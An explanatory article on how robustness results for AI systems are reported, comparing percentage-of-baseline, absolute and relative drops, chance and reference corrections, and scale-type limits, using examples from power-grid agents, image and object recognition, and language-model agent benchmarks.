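# Reporting robustness as a percentage of an unperturbed run: when it works, when it misleads, and what to do with metrics that have no baseline

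## What is a percentage of an unperturbed run, and why is it used?

A robustness test measures how well an AI system keeps working when something goes wrong. Testers run the system under normal conditions and then run it on the same tasks with a perturbation, which is a deliberate change to its inputs, tools or surroundings. For example, they might remove a sensor reading, make a web service return an error, or reword a user's request. Researchers often report the perturbed result as a percentage of the normal result, which is called the unperturbed baseline. A score of 100% means that the perturbation did not reduce performance, and 75% means that the system kept three quarters of its normal performance.

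*On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents* (Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos, 2025) reports its results this way for an AI agent that manages congestion on electricity grids. The researchers wanted to measure robustness because the European Union's AI Act requires AI systems in high-risk sectors to be robust but contains no detailed method for assessing this. Their agent monitors the flows on a power network and reconfigures the connections when lines come close to overloading. Such agents learn by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a numerical reward for good outcomes.

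The network was the IEEE 14-bus system, a small standard test grid, simulated in the open-source program Grid2Op. In each run, called an episode, the agent acts step by step until the grid fails or the episode reaches its limit of 8,064 steps (28 days at five minutes a step). The researchers averaged their results over 35 episodes. They used three kinds of perturbation: random faults like those of broken sensors, small calculated distortions of the data at every step, and attacks by a second AI system that had learned when and how to make them. All three changed only the data that reached the agent, so they could harm the grid only through the agent's decisions.

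For their main chart, the researchers divided each perturbed value by the unperturbed value of the same metric, so every unperturbed value is 100%, whether the metric is total reward, the number of steps before the grid fails, or reward per action. They explain the scale with survival time. Under the mildest random faults it was about 95%, so an agent that could run the grid for 1,000 steps undisturbed would now lose it after 950. This example is helpful, but the 95% is an average. If the undisturbed agent always reached the step limit, 33 full episodes and two that collapsed almost at once would give nearly the same figure as 35 episodes that each ended a little early. The rest of the chart ranges from under 30% to over 120%. A separate table holds the metrics that the researchers thought they could not compare with the unperturbed run, including the number of changed actions.

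### Subtracting and dividing

The same paper also defines lost reward as total reward without the perturbation minus total reward with it, so only the chart uses division. Robustness research commonly uses both subtraction and division, often side by side, to answer different questions.

Take an agent that completes 80% of its tasks normally and 60% under a perturbation. The absolute drop is 20 percentage points. The relative drop is those 20 points as a share of the original 80, which is 25%. The percentage of baseline is 60 divided by 80, or 75%. With B for the unperturbed result and P for the perturbed one:

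- absolute drop = B − P
- relative drop = (B − P) / B
- percentage of baseline = 100 × P / B

The relative drop and the percentage of baseline always add up to 100%, so a reader can calculate either from the other. The absolute drop is in the metric's own unit, and a reader can't calculate it from the percentage of baseline alone, because a fall from 80 to 60 and a fall from 8 to 6 both give 75%. In everyday wording, "performance fell by 20%" could mean an absolute drop from 80 to 60 or a relative drop from 80 to 64.

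### Why researchers divide

A score under perturbation depends on both how capable the system is under normal conditions and how much of that capability it loses when perturbed. Dividing by the baseline score measures the loss separately. In *AgentPerturb*, Xu, Han and colleagues (2026) gave ten language-model agents 25 tasks from each of two benchmarks, then repeated the tasks with information missing, superfluous or wrong. On APEX-Agents, a benchmark of professional work in banking, consulting and law, DeepSeek-V4-Flash had the best normal score of all ten, 88.0, and fell to 47.0. Kimi-K3 went from 40.0 to 39.0. DeepSeek-V4-Flash still has the higher perturbed score, so it is the better choice for a buyer who only wants the most tasks done under those conditions. But it lost 46.6% of its normal score, while Kimi-K3 lost 2.5%. An engineer deciding what to fix needs to know this, because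 DeepSeek-V4-Flash needs protection against bad information and Kimi-K3 needs to get better at the tasks themselves.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that high capability ensures robustness only at the limit of perfect accuracy. Agents are well short of that limit on realistic tasks, they argue, and researchers keep writing harder benchmarks as the agents improve. The data from Xu and colleagues mostly support them. More capable models tended to lose a smaller share of their score, but the link was weak and not statistically significant, though ten models are too few to rule out a stronger one. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Flash are one point apart on the capability index Xu and colleagues used, but on APEX-Agents Pro lost 4.4% of its score and Flash lost 46.6%. Differences like this make it hard to infer a model's robustness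 from its capability score.

Dividing by the unperturbed score also helps when comparing systems with different baselines. *Too Big to Fool* (2024), a study of how language models cope with misleading prompts, illustrates this with two hypothetical models. One falls from 80% to 75% accuracy and the other from 60% to 55%. Both lose five percentage points, but the relative drops are 6.25% and 8.33%, because the second model lost the same amount from a lower starting score.

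The gap in that example is small, but it becomes large when baselines are low, and the argument is most persuasive there. A system that completes 5% of its tasks can never lose more than five points, and one that completes none can't lose any, so a table of absolute drops would show a useless system as perfectly robust. Xu and colleagues divide for this reason, because models with low normal scores would otherwise look robust "simply because they have less to lose". On their second benchmark, Toolathlon, which covers long tasks across several software applications, Kimi-K3 fell from 32.0 to 23.0 and GLM-5.2 from 16.0 to 7.1. The absolute drops are nearly the same, at 9.0 and 8.9 points, but Kimi-K3 kept 72% of its normal score and GLM-5.2 only 44%.

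The same researchers go back to plain points when they compare kinds of perturbation instead of models. Every bar in those charts is based on the same five models, so within a benchmark there are no baseline differences to correct for.

A percentage also lets readers compare drops in metrics with different units. *PromptRobust* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) attacked the prompts of language models with typos, synonyms and irrelevant sentences on 13 datasets. It measured classification by accuracy, reading comprehension by F1 (here, overlap with the correct answer) and translation by BLEU (overlap with a human translation). A ten-point drop in BLEU is not equivalent to a ten-point drop in accuracy, so the paper defined a "performance drop rate", 1 − P / B, which is the same as the relative drop. One method of swapping in similar words lowered the models' scores by an average of 34% on a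 sentiment dataset, 31% on reading comprehension and 12% on a translation dataset.

The grid study had the same difficulty within a single experiment because it measured reward, steps and reward per action, which have different units. Reward is the hardest of the three to compare. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey of agents for this kind of task, notes that average reward is a poor basis for comparison because the reward function differs between proposed solutions. If two teams' reward functions differ only by a constant factor, dividing each agent's perturbed reward by its unperturbed reward cancels that factor and makes the agents comparable.

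### The formulas, from image recognition to agents

Much of this practice goes back to image recognition. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built a test called ImageNet-C from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. They applied 15 types of corruption, such as noise, blur, fog and changes in brightness, at five levels of severity each. Some of these are much harder than others: fog tends to hide an object more than a change in brightness does. To put them on a comparable footing, the researchers divided each model's errors by those of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012:

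corruption error = (model's error rates on one corruption, summed over five severities) / (AlexNet's error rates, summed likewise)

The average over all 15 corruptions is the mean corruption error (mCE), and AlexNet scores 100% on it by construction. The researchers chose AlexNet for convenience. They write that "any baseline will do", even an imaginary one that gets every image wrong, which would make the measure a plain average of error rates.

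The divisors vary a good deal. *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* (2021) lists them. AlexNet misclassifies 88.6% of images with Gaussian noise (random grain, as in a photograph taken in poor light) but only 56.5% of those with altered brightness. ResNet-50, a later and better classifier, has corruption errors of 80% and 57% on these two. Multiplying these by AlexNet's error rates shows that ResNet-50 misclassifies roughly 71% of the noisy images and 32% of those with altered brightness.

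Corruption error does not take account of how well the model does on clean images, and Hendrycks and Dietterich saw the problem. A classifier that is excellent on clean images and much worse on corrupted ones can still have a lower mCE than a mediocre classifier that hardly declines at all. So they added a second measure, relative corruption error, which subtracts the clean error first:

relative corruption error = (model's corrupted error − model's clean error) / (AlexNet's corrupted error − AlexNet's clean error)

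with both differences again summed over the five severities. Gaussian noise shows what the subtraction does. ResNet-50 has a clean error of 23.9%, so noise adds about 47 points to it. AlexNet has a clean error of 43.5%, and noise adds about 45. The relative corruption error of ResNet-50 is therefore about 104%. It makes far fewer mistakes than AlexNet on noisy images, 71% against 89%, but the noise itself did slightly more damage to it. The researchers found much the same across the whole benchmark. Between AlexNet and the ResNets the mCE fell from 100% to 76.7% in the case of ResNet-50, while relative corruption robustness hardly changed. Almost all of the apparent progress in robustness had come from better recognition in general.

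Later in 2019 a group working on object detection, where a program must find and label the objects in a scene, took over the 15 corruptions but divided differently. Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection*, averaged a detector's score over all corruptions and severities to get its mean performance under corruption, mPC. Then they divided that by the same detector's score on clean images:

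rPC = mPC / P_clean

This relative performance under corruption is the simplest form of a percentage of baseline. It allows a comparison across three datasets, even though one uses a different scoring rule from the other two. The same version of the Faster R-CNN detector kept 60.4% of its clean score on PASCAL VOC, 50.2% on MS COCO and 33.4% on Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes with many small objects.

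Michaelis and colleagues did not rank by this percentage, however. Their benchmark, the Robust Detection Benchmark, orders detectors by mPC, the score under corruption itself, and anyone who submits a detector must give all three numbers. The other two are there to show where a good mPC comes from. Three of their detectors on MS COCO make the point. (The "backbone" is the part of the network that turns the image into features for the rest to work on.)

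| Detector and backbone | Clean score | Score under corruption (mPC) | Percentage of baseline (rPC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet50 | 36.3 | 18.2 | 50.2% |
| Cascade Mask R-CNN, ResNet50 | 41.2 | 20.7 | 50.2% |
| Faster R-CNN, ResNeXt101-64x4d | 41.3 | 23.4 | 56.6% |

Cascade Mask R-CNN scores higher than the first detector under corruption only because its clean score is higher, since both keep the same percentage of their clean scores. The third detector has practically the same clean score as Cascade Mask R-CNN but keeps more of it under corruption. From mPC (the mean score under corruption) alone, a reader could not tell these two kinds of improvement apart.

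Work on language models has mostly kept this formula under new names. The performance drop rate of Zhu and colleagues is 1 minus the ratio of the perturbed score to the clean score, and the "relative degradation" of Xu and colleagues is the same quantity times 100. The systems being tested have changed more. An agent uses tools, reads files and takes many actions in a row, so there are many more places to apply a perturbation than in a photograph.

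The study by Rabanser and colleagues is a good example of current practice. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, with release dates from early 2024 to mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that call for web browsing, file handling and reasoning in several steps. τ-bench simulates customer service for an airline, and there the researchers used only 26 of the original 50 tasks, because an earlier check had found errors in the other 24. After measuring each agent's normal accuracy they measured it again under three sorts of perturbation: five rewordings of every instruction, faults such as failed tool calls, which they injected with a probability of 0.2, and changes to the format of tools and data. Each sort yields a ratio:

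robustness = min(Acc_perturbed / Acc_0, 1)

Acc_0 is the accuracy without perturbation. An agent that drops from 80% to 60% scores 0.75. Scores are capped at 1, so an agent that does better under perturbation gets no extra credit. The average of the three ratios is the agent's robustness score, which is combined with measures of consistency and predictability into an overall reliability score. Most models scored close to 1 on faults and format changes. Their scores differed much more when requests were reworded, which the researchers found counterintuitive because a failed tool seems like a bigger problem than a rephrased request.

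They divide because they want to measure reliability independently of capability, so that a modest agent can score well if it keeps the ability it has. They list this among their limitations, saying that using normalisation to separate the two reflects "subjective design choices" and is one of several possible strategies, whose adequacy may depend on where the agent will work. That seems right, since there is no mathematical reason to prefer a ratio to a difference. Dividing shows the share of ability lost, and a researcher who cares more about the number of failed tasks could reasonably subtract instead.

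### Other denominators

From rPC onward, the ratios above divide a system's result by its own baseline. Corruption error divides by another system's result, and the two are easy to confuse because both are percentages. ResNet-50's mCE of 76.7% means that, averaged over the corruptions, its error was about three quarters of AlexNet's, not that it kept 76.7% of its performance. A lower mCE is better.

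The measure is still in use. *Hierarchical Graph Metanetworks* (2026), a study on predicting networks' robustness from their weights, computes mCE with a small ResNet18 as the reference in place of AlexNet. It also notes that dividing every model's error on a given corruption by the same reference error keeps the models in the same order on that corruption. Dividing by each system's own baseline can change the order, because the divisor differs between systems.

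A third option is to divide by a fixed maximum. An ordinary success rate already does this, since 60% means 60 tasks out of a possible 100. In the grid simulation, the natural maximum is the episode limit of 8,064 steps. Suppose an agent survives 6,000 steps on average when undisturbed and 5,700 with a perturbation. It has kept 95% of its baseline but completed only 71% of the episode. The label "survival" could describe either percentage, so it doesn't tell readers which denominator was used. The percentage of the episode is more useful to someone worried about blackouts, while someone studying the effect of the perturbation will want the percentage of the baseline.

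Some scores combine several of these reference points. *Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes a 2020 competition that used the same simulator with a larger grid. Its scale gives −100 for an immediate blackout, 0 for matching an agent that does nothing, 80 for completing the whole scenario, and 100 for doing so with a further 20% saving in operating costs. In one track, which tested robustness, an opponent disconnected heavily loaded lines at random times. A team from Baidu won that track with 59.26. The score doesn't include a run without the opponent, so 59.26 is not a percentage of the agent's unperturbed performance and doesn't show how much the opponent reduced it.

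## For which quantities does such a percentage mean anything?

Dividing a perturbed result by its baseline cancels the unit of measurement, but the ratio still depends on where the scale's zero is. If a room warms from 10°C to 20°C, its temperature rises by 100% in Celsius but by 36% in Fahrenheit (from 50°F to 68°F). Neither percentage is meaningful, because both scales have a zero chosen for convenience.

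A percentage of baseline needs a true zero, which is a zero that means none of the quantity. The psychologist S. S. Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, sorted scales by how far one can change their numbers without spoiling them:

- On a nominal scale the numbers are only labels, like those on football shirts, and any two can swap places.
- On an ordinal scale only the order matters, as with the hardness of minerals or the grade of leather.
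- On an interval scale equal differences mean equal amounts, but the zero is a convention. Celsius temperatures and calendar dates are examples.
- On a ratio scale the zero means none, as with length, weight or a count of eggs. The only harmless change is to multiply every value by a constant, as in converting inches to feet.

A scale is not a ratio scale if it still serves its purpose after you add the same constant to every value. On such a scale, it makes no sense to call one value twice another.

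Statisticians have disputed this scheme for decades, mainly because Stevens also used it to decide which statistics researchers may calculate. In *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading* (1993), Velleman and Wilkinson argue that scale type depends on the question being asked and is not a fixed property of the data. They describe a reception where guests received raffle tickets numbered from 1 in order of arrival. When number 126 won, one guest compared it with her own ticket, treating it as a label. Then she looked around and remarked that there didn't seem to be 126 people in the room, treating it as a count.

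The criticism doesn't make percentages of Celsius temperatures meaningful. Velleman and Wilkinson recommend that analysts who have reached a conclusion check whether the data can plausibly support the kind of scale it requires. "The agent kept 75% of its performance" requires a ratio scale. But they are right that what the data can support also depends on the question. If an agent trades electricity and its reward is the profit in euros, the owner can sensibly say that profit halved, but a researcher can't infer that the agent's skill halved, because an agent that only breaks even may have traded well in a bad market.

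### Sorting the common metrics

Velleman and Wilkinson reproduce a longer list of data types by the statisticians Frederick Mosteller and John Tukey. This list suits AI metrics better than the four scales, and includes counts, amounts (which can't be negative), counted fractions (between 0 and 1), balances (positive or negative) and grades (ordered labels).

| Metric | Type | What zero means | Can it bear a percentage of baseline? |
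|---|---|---|---|
| Steps survived | Count | The system failed at once | Yes |
| Success rate | Counted fraction | No task succeeded | Yes, but counting failures gives a different answer, and guessing may score above zero |
| Cost in money or time | Amount | The system spent nothing | Yes, though above 100% is now worse |
| Reward | Balance | Whatever the designer chose | Only if zero means something for the question and both results are positive |
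| Judge's rating from 1 to 5 | Grade | The scale has no zero | No |
| Similarity score | Depends on the formula | No overlap, or nothing in particular | Sometimes |

A percentage of a judge's rating isn't meaningful because the numbers are labels for grades. If an answer falls from 4 to 2 on a scale of 1 to 5, it keeps 50% of its rating. If the same judge had labeled the grades 0 to 4, the answer would fall from 3 to 1 and keep 33%. The step from 1 to 2 may also represent a bigger difference in quality than the step from 4 to 5. Stevens accepted that averaging such grades often gives useful results, even though it strictly assumes equal steps, but a percentage of an average rating is much harder to defend. A simple alternative is to report the share of answers rated 4 or higher, which is a success rate and has a true zero.

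Similarity scores differ in whether zero means no similarity. A measure of word overlap such as BLEU is zero when two texts have nothing in common. Cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two lists of numbers representing the texts, runs from −1 to 1, and unrelated texts often score well above zero. Suppose they score 0.3 on average. A score that falls from 0.9 to 0.6 is then at 67% of baseline, but at 50% if both scores are measured from the level of unrelated texts.

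### Rewards

Reward is the metric most likely to fail Stevens's test, because the designer of a reinforcement-learning task decides how many points each step earns. Suppose an episode always lasts 100 steps, and a perturbation lowers an agent's total reward from 200 to 150, which is 75% of the unperturbed total. If the designer had added 8 points to every step, the same behavior would have earned 1,000 without the perturbation and 950 with it, or 95%. If the designer had instead subtracted 1.5 points per step, the totals would have been 50 and 0, or 0%.

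| Reward function | Unperturbed | Perturbed | Absolute drop | Percentage of baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 200 | 150 | 50 | 75% |
| 8 points added per step | 1,000 | 950 | 50 | 95% |
| 1.5 points subtracted per step | 50 | 0 | 50 | 0% |

No experiment can show which percentage is right, because the three reward functions define the same task. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) explain in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* that when all episodes have the same length, adding a constant to the reward at each step doesn't change the ranking of policies (rules for choosing actions). Every policy's total rises by the same amount, the constant times the episode length.

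This no longer holds when the agent's behaviour affects how long the episode lasts. Knox and colleagues give the example of an agent that loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal, so the best policy is to get there quickly. If each step earned 1 point instead, the best policy would be never to reach the goal. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same effect in the mathematics of agents that must satisfy a survival constraint, calling a constant added to the reward a "uniform survival incentive".

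Grid control is one such task, since a blackout ends the episode. Suppose one agent earns 3 points per step and has a blackout after 60 steps, for a total of 180, while a more cautious agent earns 1.5 points per step and lasts all 100, for a total of 150. If both agents earned 8 more points per step, the totals would be 660 and 950, and the cautious agent would rank first.

Even the absolute drop depends on the constant here. Suppose an agent earns 200 points over 100 steps when undisturbed, and 150 points over 60 steps when perturbed. The drop is 50 points and the percentage of baseline is 75%. Adding 8 points per step raises the totals to 1,000 and 630, so the drop becomes 370 points and the percentage 63%. The larger the constant, the closer the percentage gets to 60%, the share of steps survived. If most of the reward comes from keeping the grid running, the reward percentage will therefore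 be close to the survival percentage. A reader needs to know the reward function to interpret the reward bars in the power-grid study's chart, including those for reward per action.

One remedy is to make all episodes equally long. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023), a study of agents that learn from human preferences, suggests treating a finished episode as if it continued with zero reward at every later step. Testers could pad short episodes to full length in the same way, so that a constant added to every step, including the padding, would raise every total by the same amount. But someone still has to decide that a step after the end is worth zero, which is easier to accept when a game has finished than when a city has lost power.

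Percentages also mislead when total rewards are negative. If an agent's reward falls from −50 to −100, dividing gives 200%, so an agent that got worse appears to have doubled its performance. An agent that improves from −50 to −25 gets 50%. If the baseline is zero, the percentage is undefined, and some metrics, such as the action-change rate, have a baseline of zero by construction.

### Accuracy or errors

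A success rate has a true zero, but it also has a maximum, and a researcher can count down from there just as well. Consider two classifiers:

| Classifier | Accuracy | Share of accuracy kept | Error rate | Perturbed errors as a percentage of baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 99% → 97% | 98% | 1% → 3% | 300% |
| B | 90% → 85% | 94% | 10% → 15% | 150% |

A keeps more of its accuracy than B, but A's errors triple while B's rise by half. Both calculations are correct, and both measures have a true zero, which is no correct answers for accuracy and no errors for error rate. Velleman and Wilkinson use percentages as an example of data that don't fit Stevens's scale types, because percentages have a limit at each end.

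Whether to compute the percentage from successes or from errors should depend on the consequences of the errors. In 1,000 cases, the perturbation raises A's errors from 10 to 30 and B's from 100 to 150. If staff correct each error by hand, A's team has three times as much work as it planned for, although B's team still has five times as much as A's. Subtracting one rate from the other gives the same result either way, because A worsens by 2 percentage points and B by 5 whether one counts successes or errors.

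The two percentages differ most when the baseline is high. A system that falls from 99.9% to 99.0% keeps 99.1% of its accuracy but makes ten times as many errors. The error rate is better to report for systems that people rely on to be right nearly always, because the percentage of accuracy kept barely changes even when errors multiply.

A reader can convert one percentage into the other only with the baseline. If a system has baseline accuracy B and keeps a share k of it, then

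perturbed errors / baseline errors = (1 − kB) / (1 − B)

This also matters when comparing the image-recognition measures described earlier, because corruption error counts mistakes and relative performance under corruption counts successes.

### Chance level

Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2020), in *Addressing Neural Network Robustness with Mixup and Targeted Labeling Adversarial Training*, measured the robustness of image classifiers as perturbed accuracy divided by clean accuracy. They warned that an untrained model that answers at random gets a perfect score of 1, because its chance-level accuracy is the same on clean and corrupted images. They therefore compared the robustness scores of two models only when the models' clean accuracies were similar.

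That works for choosing between similar models, but the percentage for each model still includes its lucky guesses. The usual correction subtracts the chance level from both results:

corrected percentage = 100 × (score − chance) / (baseline − chance)

Suppose a system's score falls from 40% to 30% on a test with four options per question. The uncorrected percentage is 75%. Chance is 25%, so the system has gone from 15 points above chance to 5, and the corrected percentage is 33%.

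A simple model of guessing shows why the corrected number is more sensible. It assumes that the system can answer a share K of the questions without guessing, and that it guesses on the rest and gets a quarter of those right. Its score is K + (1 − K)/4. A score of 40% then means that it can answer 20% of the questions without guessing, and a score of 30% means 6.7%, a third as many. Real systems are less clear-cut, because partial knowledge can rule out one or two options. The model is still closer to the truth than one that assumes no correct answers come from guessing.

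Correcting for chance matters much less when there are many possible answers. Laugros and colleagues used 100 classes of photographs, so chance was about 1%. One of their ResNet-50 classifiers had a clean accuracy of 69.4% and a robustness score of 0.15 against fog, which the correction lowers to about 0.14. In agent benchmarks, where a task may need dozens of correct actions, random actions rarely succeed, but an agent that does nothing may still pass some tasks, such as those where the right response is to refuse a request. Testers should measure how often this happens before they assume that chance is zero. A test on which 90% of the correct answers are "no" needs the same check, because a program that always answers "no" would score 90%.

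A corrected percentage can be negative, which is sometimes informative. On the four-option test, a fall from 40% to 20% gives −33%, so the perturbed system did worse than guessing. Deliberate attacks can cause this because an attacker looks for changes that lead to wrong answers.

McCoppin, Dawson and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness with Expected Viable Performance*, would move the zero higher still. They describe an existing measure that adds up only the accuracy above a random classifier's, over perturbations of increasing size. They object that a classifier slightly better than chance is useless, and give the example of a mail-sorting system that costs more than it saves once its error rate passes 5%. Their own measure treats any accuracy below a minimum useful level as zero. Ideally the user sets that level from costs and benefits, but the researchers also offer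 a default based on the number of classes: 75% for two classes, 25% for ten and 1.7% for a thousand. Their formula gives about 47% for four options, so the four-option system in the earlier example would count as useless even before the perturbation. That may be the most helpful result for someone deciding whether to use the system, but it discards the information a developer needs to see whether the system is improving.

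### Subtracting a reference score

The chance correction has a close relative in research on game-playing agents, where the score of a random policy takes the place of the chance level. *ANO* (2026), a study of a training method for such agents, uses the standard formula for Atari games:

human-normalised score = (agent − random) / (human − random)

For robustness, the same subtraction works with the agent's own baseline in place of the human score, giving (perturbed − random) / (baseline − random). Dividing the perturbed human-normalised score by the unperturbed one gives the same result, because their shared denominator, (human − random), cancels.

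The reference scores listed in *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) show how much subtracting the random policy's score can matter. In Pong the score is the player's points minus the opponent's, so zero means a level game. A random policy averages −20.7 and a professional human tester 14.6. If a perturbation reduces an agent's score from 14.6 to 0, the plain percentage of baseline is 0%, although the agent still wins as many points as its opponent. It has kept 59% of its advantage over the random policy. In Crazy Climber the plain percentage is too high instead. The random policy scores 10,780.5 and the human 35,829.4, so an agent that fell from the human score to the random one would appear to keep 30% of its performance, although it would be playing no better than the random policy.

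Subtracting a reference also fixes the reward example if episode length is constant. Suppose a random policy earns 100 points under the original reward function, 900 when the designer adds 8 points per step, and −50 when the designer subtracts 1.5 per step. The corrected percentage is 50% in all three cases because the constant cancels in both differences. If a random policy ends the episode early, it receives the constant fewer times, so the constant no longer cancels.

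The subtraction is essential. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012), which introduced Atari games as a test for general agents, considered dividing each score by the size of the random agent's score without subtracting anything. In Freeway the random agent scores close to zero, so dividing by its score turned ordinary scores of 10 to 20 into thousands. Adding a constant to the scores also changed the results.

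Even with the subtraction, the percentage is meaningful only if the baseline is better than the reference. *Absolute Policy Optimization* (2023) compared a new training algorithm with an older one, TRPO, by subtracting the random score from both and dividing, so that TRPO scored 100%. In some games both algorithms could do worse than random, which made both differences negative. The study then inverted the fraction so that the better algorithm would still score above 100%. With this change, the percentage can fall sharply when the new algorithm improves. If TRPO is 50 points below random and the new algorithm is 1 point below, the new algorithm scores 5,000%. If it improves by two points, to 1 point above random, it scores −2%. The study acknowledges that the formula is wrong when only TRPO is below random, but reports that this never happened in its data. When the baseline is below the reference,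 it would be safer to report the scores without a percentage.

Researchers also have to choose the reference. The two 2026 Atari studies take most or all of their random and human scores from a 2015 paper, which makes results comparable across studies as long as the game settings match. *ANO* also sets the random score for Swimmer, a simulated swimming robot, to zero because random movement achieves so little. For a power grid, a do-nothing agent is a more natural reference than one that flips switches at random, and the grid competition described earlier used it as its zero. The corrected percentage then shows how much of the agent's benefit over inaction survives the perturbation, which is close to what a grid operator would want to know.

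### Dividing by a fixed range

Another approach is to divide every system's result on a task by the same number. Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *ARB4WM*, tested four agents that control simulated robots from camera images while an attacker made small changes to the images. They averaged each agent's performance over attacks of increasing strength, then divided by 1,000 for tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, where the score has a fixed scale, and by 1 for robot-arm tasks scored by success rate. This avoids unstable baselines and makes a given loss of points count equally for every agent.

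But the result combines ability with robustness, as mean performance under corruption (mPC) does in object detection. It is not a percentage of baseline, even though Zhang and colleagues call it "clean-normalized". Without any attack, their Dreamer agent averaged 943.22 on the Control Suite and Dreamer-Pro 859.03. If an attack had no effect on Dreamer-Pro, it would score 0.859. Dreamer would get the same score after losing almost 9% of its normal performance. Zhang and colleagues also print the clean scores, so readers can work out the share of performance each agent kept.

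If a range has a minimum other than zero, the minimum must be subtracted too. *Generalized Data Distribution Iteration* (2022) describes the usual form for games, (score − minimum) / (maximum − minimum), which puts every score between 0 and 1. It points out that such a score doesn't show how an agent compares with an average human. The limits may also be far from the scores real agents get. If no agent gets beyond a tenth of the range, a complete collapse will look like a small drop.

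Taking the limits from the agents in the study solves that problem but makes each score depend on which agents are included. *The Arcade Learning Environment* gave the worst algorithm on each game 0 and the best 1. On Venture, one algorithm scored 1.0 although none came close to human performance. Adding a new algorithm to the comparison can also change the other algorithms' scores.

### A test for any metric

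Before dividing a perturbed result by its baseline, a reader can check the following:

1. Say what a score of zero would mean in plain words. "The grid failed immediately" is a good answer, and "the designer's points happened to cancel out" is not.
2. Add 100 to both results. If the new numbers would describe the system just as well, the percentage is arbitrary. Report the absolute drop, or subtract a reference score first. If episodes vary in length, report the length as well.
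3. Find out what a system would score by guessing, acting at random or doing nothing. If that is well above zero, subtract it.
4. Check that the baseline is clearly positive, both before and after any subtraction.
5. Recalculate with failures in place of successes. If the conclusion changes, print both raw rates.

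## Can dividing by the baseline change which system looks more robust?

Yes, it can. In the AgentPerturb results on Toolathlon, Kimi-K3 lost 9.0 points from a baseline of 32.0, and Qwen3.8-Max lost 4.9 points from a baseline of 12.0. Qwen3.8-Max looks more robust in points. After dividing by the baseline, Kimi-K3 looks more robust, because it lost 28.1% of its score and Qwen3.8-Max lost 40.8%.

Xu and colleagues paired normal runs with perturbed runs of the same tasks. Each perturbation altered one of four things an agent relies on: the user's request, the written procedures, the context carried over from earlier conversation, or the tool descriptions. The altered part had missing, superfluous or wrong information, which makes 12 kinds of perturbation. Every model attempted each of the 25 tasks once normally and once under each kind, so it ran 300 perturbed episodes per benchmark. A separate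 language model checked that each altered task kept the same goal and could still be completed. For example, the agent could ask the simulated user for missing information.

| Model | APEX-Agents | Drop in points | Relative drop | Toolathlon | Drop in points | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 85.5 → 80.6 | 4.9 | 5.7% | 34.0 → 29.7 | 4.3 | 12.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 81.0 → 68.2 | 12.8 | 15.8% | 32.0 → 28.3 | 3.7 | 11.6% |
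| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84.0 → 80.3 | 3.7 | 4.4% | 32.0 → 24.1 | 7.9 | 24.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 88.0 → 47.0 | 41.0 | 46.6% | 28.0 → 21.4 | 6.6 | 23.6% |
| Kimi-K3 | 40.0 → 39.0 | 1.0 | 2.5% | 32.0 → 23.0 | 9.0 | 28.1% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 68.0 → 58.4 | 9.6 | 14.1% | 24.0 → 16.4 | 7.6 | 31.7% |
| Hunyuan-3-High | 64.0 → 54.1 | 9.9 | 15.5% | 16.0 → 8.3 | 7.7 | 48.1% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 64.0 → 36.4 | 27.6 | 43.1% | 12.0 → 7.1 | 4.9 | 40.8% |
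| GLM-5.2 | 72.0 → 52.3 | 19.7 | 27.4% | 16.0 → 7.1 | 8.9 | 55.6% |
| GLM-5.1 | 56.0 → 33.3 | 22.7 | 40.5% | 24.0 → 18.7 | 5.3 | 22.1% |
| Average | 70.3 → 55.0 | 15.3 | 21.8% | 25.0 → 18.4 | 6.6 | 26.4% |

On APEX-Agents, the two measures rank all ten models in the same order. On Toolathlon, they order 10 of the 45 pairs of models differently. Kimi-K3 ranks last by drop in points but sixth by relative drop, while Qwen3.8-Max ranks third by drop in points but eighth by relative drop.

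The two measures also rank the benchmarks differently. Scores on APEX-Agents fell by more points on average (15.3 against 6.6), but scores on Toolathlon fell by a larger percentage (26.4% against 21.8%). Xu and colleagues use only the relative drop for this comparison, because APEX-Agents gives partial credit and Toolathlon doesn't. Dividing by the baseline doesn't solve that problem. Suppose a perturbation makes an otherwise perfect agent get a quarter of every task wrong. Its score falls by 25% with partial credit and by 100% with all-or-nothing grading. The gap between 21.8% and 26.4% is small enough that the difference in grading alone could explain it.

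### When the order changes

Suppose one system has baseline B₁ and loses D₁ points, another has baseline B₂ and loses D₂ points, and D₁ is the larger loss. Dividing reverses their order if

1 < D₁/D₂ < B₁/B₂

Kimi-K3 lost 1.8 times as many points as Qwen3.8-Max on Toolathlon, but its baseline is 2.7 times as high, so it lost a smaller share of its baseline.

So reversals require baselines that are far apart and drops that are close together. On APEX-Agents, the highest baseline is only 2.2 times the lowest, but the drops range from 1 point to 41, so the baselines hardly matter. On Toolathlon, the baselines differ by a factor of up to 2.8 and the drops by a factor of up to 2.4. When two systems have nearly equal baselines, the choice of measure usually matters little.

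### Low baselines

Xu and colleagues divide by the baseline because weak models have fewer points to lose, but dividing also magnifies small losses from low baselines. Each point that Qwen3.8-Max loses on Toolathlon is 8.3% of its baseline, compared with 3.1% for Kimi-K3. Qwen3.8-Max's baseline is also uncertain because it comes from only three solved tasks.

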